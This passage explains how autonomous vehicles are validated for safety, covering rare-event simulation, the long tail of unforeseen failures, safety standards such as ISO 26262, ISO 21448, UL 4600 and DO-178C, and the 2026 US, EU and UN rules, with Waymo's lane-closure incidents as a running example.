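Suppose the car crashes only when another vehicle cuts in very close, which happens in one encounter out of 100,000, and that the car crashes in a tenth of those cases. The engineers can simulate only close cut-ins and count each crash as 1/100,000 of a crash. They then need about 900 runs for the same precision, less than 1/100,000 of the original number.

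In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated road users to behave dangerously at critical moments. Their method evaluated a car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving could.

The weakness is the assumption about where crashes happen. If the car in the example also crashed in one in every 200,000 encounters with a coned-off lane, and the engineers never simulated cones, the estimate would miss those crashes. The calculation would still give a precise answer, with nothing to indicate that it was too low. Mixing in ordinary driving helps only if there is enough of it to include the missing situation.

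### Situations that nobody listed

Koopman, who later analysed the Cruise dragging, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that a company can keep finding and fixing failures without becoming much safer if the remaining failures come from a very large number of rare situations.

Two hypothetical systems each fail ten times per million miles. The first has ten weaknesses, each causing one failure per million miles. The second has 100,000 weaknesses, each causing one failure per 10 billion miles. Both companies drive 10 million miles and permanently fix every weakness they encounter. The first company will almost certainly find all ten weaknesses and nearly eliminate its system's failures. The second will find about 100 of the 100,000, reducing its system's failure rate by only 0.1 percent.

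Real systems probably have weaknesses of both kinds. Waymo's recalls mostly concern the more common kind, since any sensible list of things a car must handle includes gates, school buses and roadworks. The company had thought of these situations but had not tested them well enough, or had not found a fix that worked everywhere. Better scenario and regression tests can address that, but they help less with Koopman's long list of rare situations. For those, a car needs a safe general response, such as slowing down when the scene is unfamiliar.

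### Learning through staged deployment

Waymo expands in stages to deal with what it cannot foresee. According to Paoletto, it starts with closed-course trials and moves on to phased testing on public roads. Wilkins reports that a Waymo spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps" in validating the technology as the company moves to more complex driving.

This reasoning is sound within limits. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites Bishop and colleagues, who call it "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it inevitable because any claim of extremely high safety has some chance of being wrong. A company that has driven a million miles without an injury can be 95 percent confident that its injury rate is below three per million miles. It should therefore expect fewer than three injuries if it drives another million miles,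 but the same evidence allows for almost 300 if it jumps straight to 100 million.

Waymo can also argue that delaying deployment leads to avoidable injuries. It estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The true reduction is probably smaller, because people driving themselves would not have driven the empty miles between rides, but it is still likely to be large.

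Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, is less willing to let companies set the pace. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it can stay hidden until a situation exposes it. She considers neural network failures hard to predict and warns of "model drift" when a fleet moves to a place with different vehicles or roads. She does not want a ban and agrees with Waymo that real-world testing is essential, but she objects to companies that police themselves and cut corners to reach the market.

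Her example of drift is the Cruise car that hit an articulated bus. She writes that its software predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data on the bus. If so, the crash was a fusion failure as well as a prediction error, though Cruise's recall filing does not mention rejected lidar data. She also wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but Waymo now reports about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers.

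Koopman raises a more basic objection in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), arguing that a good average does not excuse negligent driving in particular situations, or a shift of risk onto people who get no benefit from the technology. Road workers are one example, because unlike passengers, they cannot choose whether to take on the risk of a driverless car.

The freeway case supports both critics on the pace of deployment. Waymo limited the harm and withdrew its cars each time the failures became serious. But it returned to freeways nine days after it began to install the June software, and the public record does not show what evidence it required before returning. It could have first sent cars with a trained driver at the wheel through real closures. Ten such cars, each passing three closures a night, would need about ten nights to pass 299 without a mistake, enough to support a success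 rate of 99 percent. A target of 99.9 percent would take about 100 nights, spread over different cities, cone layouts and traffic conditions.

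## Safety standards and independent review

Waymo took its cars off freeways after they drove into construction zones in the spring of 2026, and it decided for itself that they were ready to return in June. US federal rules don't require a company to show a regulator its test results before a driverless car carries passengers. Engineers have detailed standards for what such evidence should contain, but most are voluntary. In Europe, an authority has to approve the car before it can carry passengers.

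### Broken parts and inadequate designs

The international standard ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), covers functional safety, which means protection against hazards from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit, a frozen camera feed or a programming error. For each malfunction, engineers rate how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. At level D, the usual target for dangerous hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours.

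Engineers can meet a level D requirement with two channels built to level B if the channels are sufficiently independent. The standard therefore requires engineers to look for failures that both channels could share. In an aircraft, that search would have to include ordinary causes, such as the rinse water that froze in two of three sensors before the crash near Perpignan.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It addresses hazards that occur when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, and hazards from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

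ISO 21448 treats thick fog as a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the design. A camera in fog still works as designed, so an analysis of malfunctions finds no fault. The developer has to estimate the risk and reduce it, for example by adding radar, slowing the car or excluding fog from the operational design domain. If moisture had instead entered through a cracked housing and misted the lens from inside, the picture might look the same, but the hazard would fall under ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions.

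The two standards apply only to road vehicles, but the distinction also works for aircraft and spacecraft.

| Failure | Kind of hazard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pothole turns a lidar in its mounting | Malfunction | The sensor no longer points where the design says |
| Uber's software discards a pedestrian's track history | Inadequate design | The software followed its rules |
| A lunar lander rejects its working altimeter | Inadequate design | The check did what its designers intended |
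| Qantas 72 pitches down | Both | One unit sent false data, and the algorithm's rules let them through |

A company could therefore follow ISO 26262 thoroughly and still release software with Uber's prediction rules. ISO 21448 is more relevant to such flaws but harder to satisfy. Developers can test the hazardous scenarios they know about, but they then have to search for unknown ones by driving and simulation until the remaining risk meets a target they choose and justify themselves.

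### What developers must show about their data

A neural network can fail to detect a pedestrian without malfunctioning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers both malfunctions and inadequate performance of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for guidance on subjects not yet ready for a full standard. It treats a dataset much like a safety-related part. Developers specify what the data must contain, check the result, analyse how gaps or errors could lead to harm, and maintain the dataset after release.

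AMLAS, a free method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, sets out the work in six stages, from defining the network's role to installing it in the vehicle. Each stage produces part of an argument that the network is safe. The data have to meet requirements of four kinds, shown here for a pedestrian detector:

- Relevance: the images come from the kinds of camera and road that the car will use.
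- Completeness: they include people away from crosswalks, at night and pushing bicycles.
- Accuracy: annotators have marked half-hidden people too.
- Balance: rare groups, such as wheelchair users, appear often enough for the network to learn them.

AMLAS also keeps the final test data away from the team that trains the network. This stops developers from tuning the network to the test, but it doesn't prevent leakage if the team collecting the test data records the same streets that appear in the training data.

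The completeness requirement would have prompted Uber to consider people crossing between crosswalks. However, applying AMLAS only to the recognition network would not have caught the rule that discarded track history, because that rule was in another part of the software. Neither document specifies how many examples are enough.

### What a safety case has to contain

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. Koopman led the original drafting. According to the National Academies, developers must support each safety claim with evidence and logical reasoning. The standard lists many topics that this safety case must address, from sensor faults to maintenance, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test. Someone independent of the development team must assess the case, although that person may work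 for the same company.

The claim "the system notices when two sensors disagree" is too vague to test. Engineers might restate it as "if the camera and the lidar place the same object more than 1 m apart for half a second, the software flags the disagreement within another half second in at least 99 percent of cases."

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors rarely exceed 1 m | Differences between the two sensors in ordinary driving | Errors may grow in rain or on hills |
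| The software flags real disagreements | 299 independent fault-injection cases without a miss | Engineers injected only faults they had thought of |
| The software pairs readings of the same object correctly | Labelled recordings of crowded streets | Readings that disagree are the hardest to pair |
| The car responds safely to a flag | Closed-loop tests in simulation and on a track | Frequent false alerts may tempt engineers to weaken the response |

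The weakest step is pairing readings from different sensors, because the software pairs them by how close together they are. If a lidar has turned in its mounting and places a pedestrian 3 m from where the camera does, the software may register two people, each detected by only one sensor. It then finds no disagreement between the sensors, and a larger position error makes this more likely.

Engineers could close the gap by also flagging any object that only one sensor detects when both should. This would cause many more alerts, because Cao and colleagues found that the camera alone detected about one traffic cone in six. The safety case would also need a separate claim about cases where both sensors give the same wrong result.

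UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking their claims after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. Here, a slower program could re-examine each day's recordings with hindsight and count the disagreements the car missed. If it missed more than one in 100, the claim would be false and the company would have to revise its safety case.

### Why aviation's method fits neural networks poorly

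Aircraft makers normally follow DO-178C, a software standard that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept. Engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to confirm that every line serves one. For the most critical software, tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome.

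A neural network gives this method little to work with. The code for one unit in a typical network amounts to

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x values are inputs and training sets the weights w and the offset b. Engineers can trace this line to the requirement "compute the unit's output", and a single image may run it millions of times. But whether the network recognises a runway depends on the weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the runway from 3 km". A network with random weights would pass the same code-tracing checks.

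The National Academies similarly note that a conventional component has a written specification, while a learned one has only a set of training examples as its specification. Mathematical proof cannot yet solve this problem either. According to the National Academies, methods for proving properties of networks can handle only networks orders of magnitude smaller than current perception models.

Tracing has limits for ordinary software too. It would not have revealed the flaw behind Qantas 72, because the code correctly implemented a faulty algorithm.

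EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, adds a learning process to the usual development steps. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data cover them, and verify the trained network. They then verify it again on the aircraft's hardware, since converting a network for a smaller processor can change its output. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

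The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It would extend requirements tracing to the data and the trained model. The work starts with networks that stop learning before installation, so that the version in the aircraft is the one engineers tested. Manufacturers would still need an aviation authority to accept the method.

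### What the National Academies found

The National Academies' 2025 report describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and presents findings rather than formal recommendations. According to the National Academies' summary, its central technical finding is that machine learning components are not yet reliable enough for safety-critical use because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events. To fix this, developers would have to verify that the components are accurate throughout the operating domain, not just on average.

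The National Academies also found that components need realistic estimates of their own uncertainty, and that developers must test whether models rely on shortcuts. They advise that a separate team define and collect the test data. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that is a good sign that the requirements are valid.

A car needs detectors that recognise unfamiliar objects and notice when it has left its design domain. Tests of these detectors assume that the unfamiliar cases developers have collected resemble those the car will meet. Nobody can check this assumption before deployment, which limits what any review before release can achieve.

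The National Academies committee believes manufacturers should demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it is widely used. It suggests something like a driving test, with experts changing the scenarios regularly so that companies cannot design their systems around specific ones. It also wants an independent body to analyse incidents, including near misses, and a process that forces companies to correct the causes.

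In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), the committee's chair, George Pappas, describes a more basic difference. Safety engineers make a system safe by restricting where it operates, while machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

### Which rules are binding

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600, AMLAS | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
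| DO-178C | Voluntary in form, but the usual route to approval of aircraft software |
| EASA's concept paper and the SAE/EUROCAE work | Not binding |
| US federal vehicle safety standards | Binding, but none covers how an ADS must drive |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Binding |
| UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance | In force since September 2024 in countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation 185, on ADS | Not yet in force |
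| UN Global Technical Regulation 26, on ADS | Adopted; each country decides whether to make it law |

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek a recall. The National Academies note that the FAA generally gets involved early in an aircraft system's development, while NHTSA more often gets involved near the end. States can add their own requirements. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for instance, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, after they drove into closed lanes in a second series of incidents.

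NHTSA plans to change this in part. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, before the end of the current presidential term. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects regulatory documents, the public can comment until July 2027, and the proposed chapters include safety cases and driving through roadworks.

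Congress has considered going further. A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The bill would require safety cases, but Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told a hearing on the draft that companies would not have to submit them routinely to NHTSA, according to Smart Cities Dive. By June, the responsible committee had passed part of a larger transport bill without major provisions on automated vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026). A separate proposal would require safety cases for heavy commercial vehicles, but most robotaxis fall outside it, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*.

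The European Union requires type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedure and technical requirements for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

UN Regulation 185 would bring a similar system to many other countries. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind Regulation 185. It is a party to the agreement behind Global Technical Regulation 26, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that such a regulation does not automatically change US law.

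The UN rules centre on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring after release. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to apply that comparison, and the rules set no numerical threshold. A car that repeatedly enters closed lanes would clearly fall short, but the rules do not specify how many closures it must handle correctly before release.

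### Approval first or recalls afterwards

Self-certification can expose the public to a flaw before any regulator examines it. NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) made this argument to the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, the day after the board adopted its findings on Uber's crash in Tempe. He called NHTSA's reactive approach to driver-assistance systems "misguided". He wanted NHTSA to require a safety report from each company testing automated cars and to evaluate whether its plans included appropriate safeguards. An outside reviewer has no launch date to meet and can require tests that the company would prefer to skip.

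Defenders of self-certification can argue that delaying deployment allows preventable crashes. Waymo's estimate of 841 avoided injury crashes is about 3.1 per million miles. If a review prevented 10 million miles of driving in new cities, about 31 more injury crashes would happen, assuming that Waymo's cars performed as well there. This argument is strong for a company with Waymo's record but weak for a new entrant, whose cars might be worse than human drivers.

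Review delays matter more for urgent fixes than for routine updates, because in a routine update the old version can stay in use during the review. Cruise installed new software two days after its bus crash, and a lengthy review would have meant either running the faulty version or taking the fleet off the road. Frequent retraining also adds to the review workload. A paper summarised on GlobalAutoRegs treats every retrained network as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment.

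US law favours rules that let manufacturers check their own compliance. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that federal standards must "be stated in objective terms". Safety cases fit this approach poorly because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. A fixed test avoids that disagreement, but companies can tune their software to pass it.

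Approval in advance does not guarantee safety either. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX before airlines flew it, relying partly on Boeing's own employees for the checks. Under the UN system, countries that apply a regulation recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's mistake can affect many markets.

Reviewers also depend on what the developer lets them examine. A reviewer who receives only a summary can check its logic, but needs the recordings to check whether the 299 cases in the safety case above were independent. According to Sidley, authorities applying the UN rules may demand demonstrations, audits and additional tests. However, a British paper from September 2026, available on GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provision for assessing them. Japan has also raised the concern that when one network handles the whole driving task,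 investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause, even with full access.

These limits favour a review focused on what outsiders can test. Before a company launches its first driverless service, and before each move to a new kind of road, a reviewer could examine the safety case and test the software in scenarios the developer has never seen. The company could release urgent fixes immediately and have them reviewed afterwards. Recalls would still be necessary for failures that nobody had foreseen.

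Running a hidden set of 299 simulated lane closures, at 30 seconds each, would take one computer about two and a half hours. Building realistic closures and connecting the simulator to each company's software would take far more work. The reviewer would also have to replace the scenarios once developers learned what was in them.
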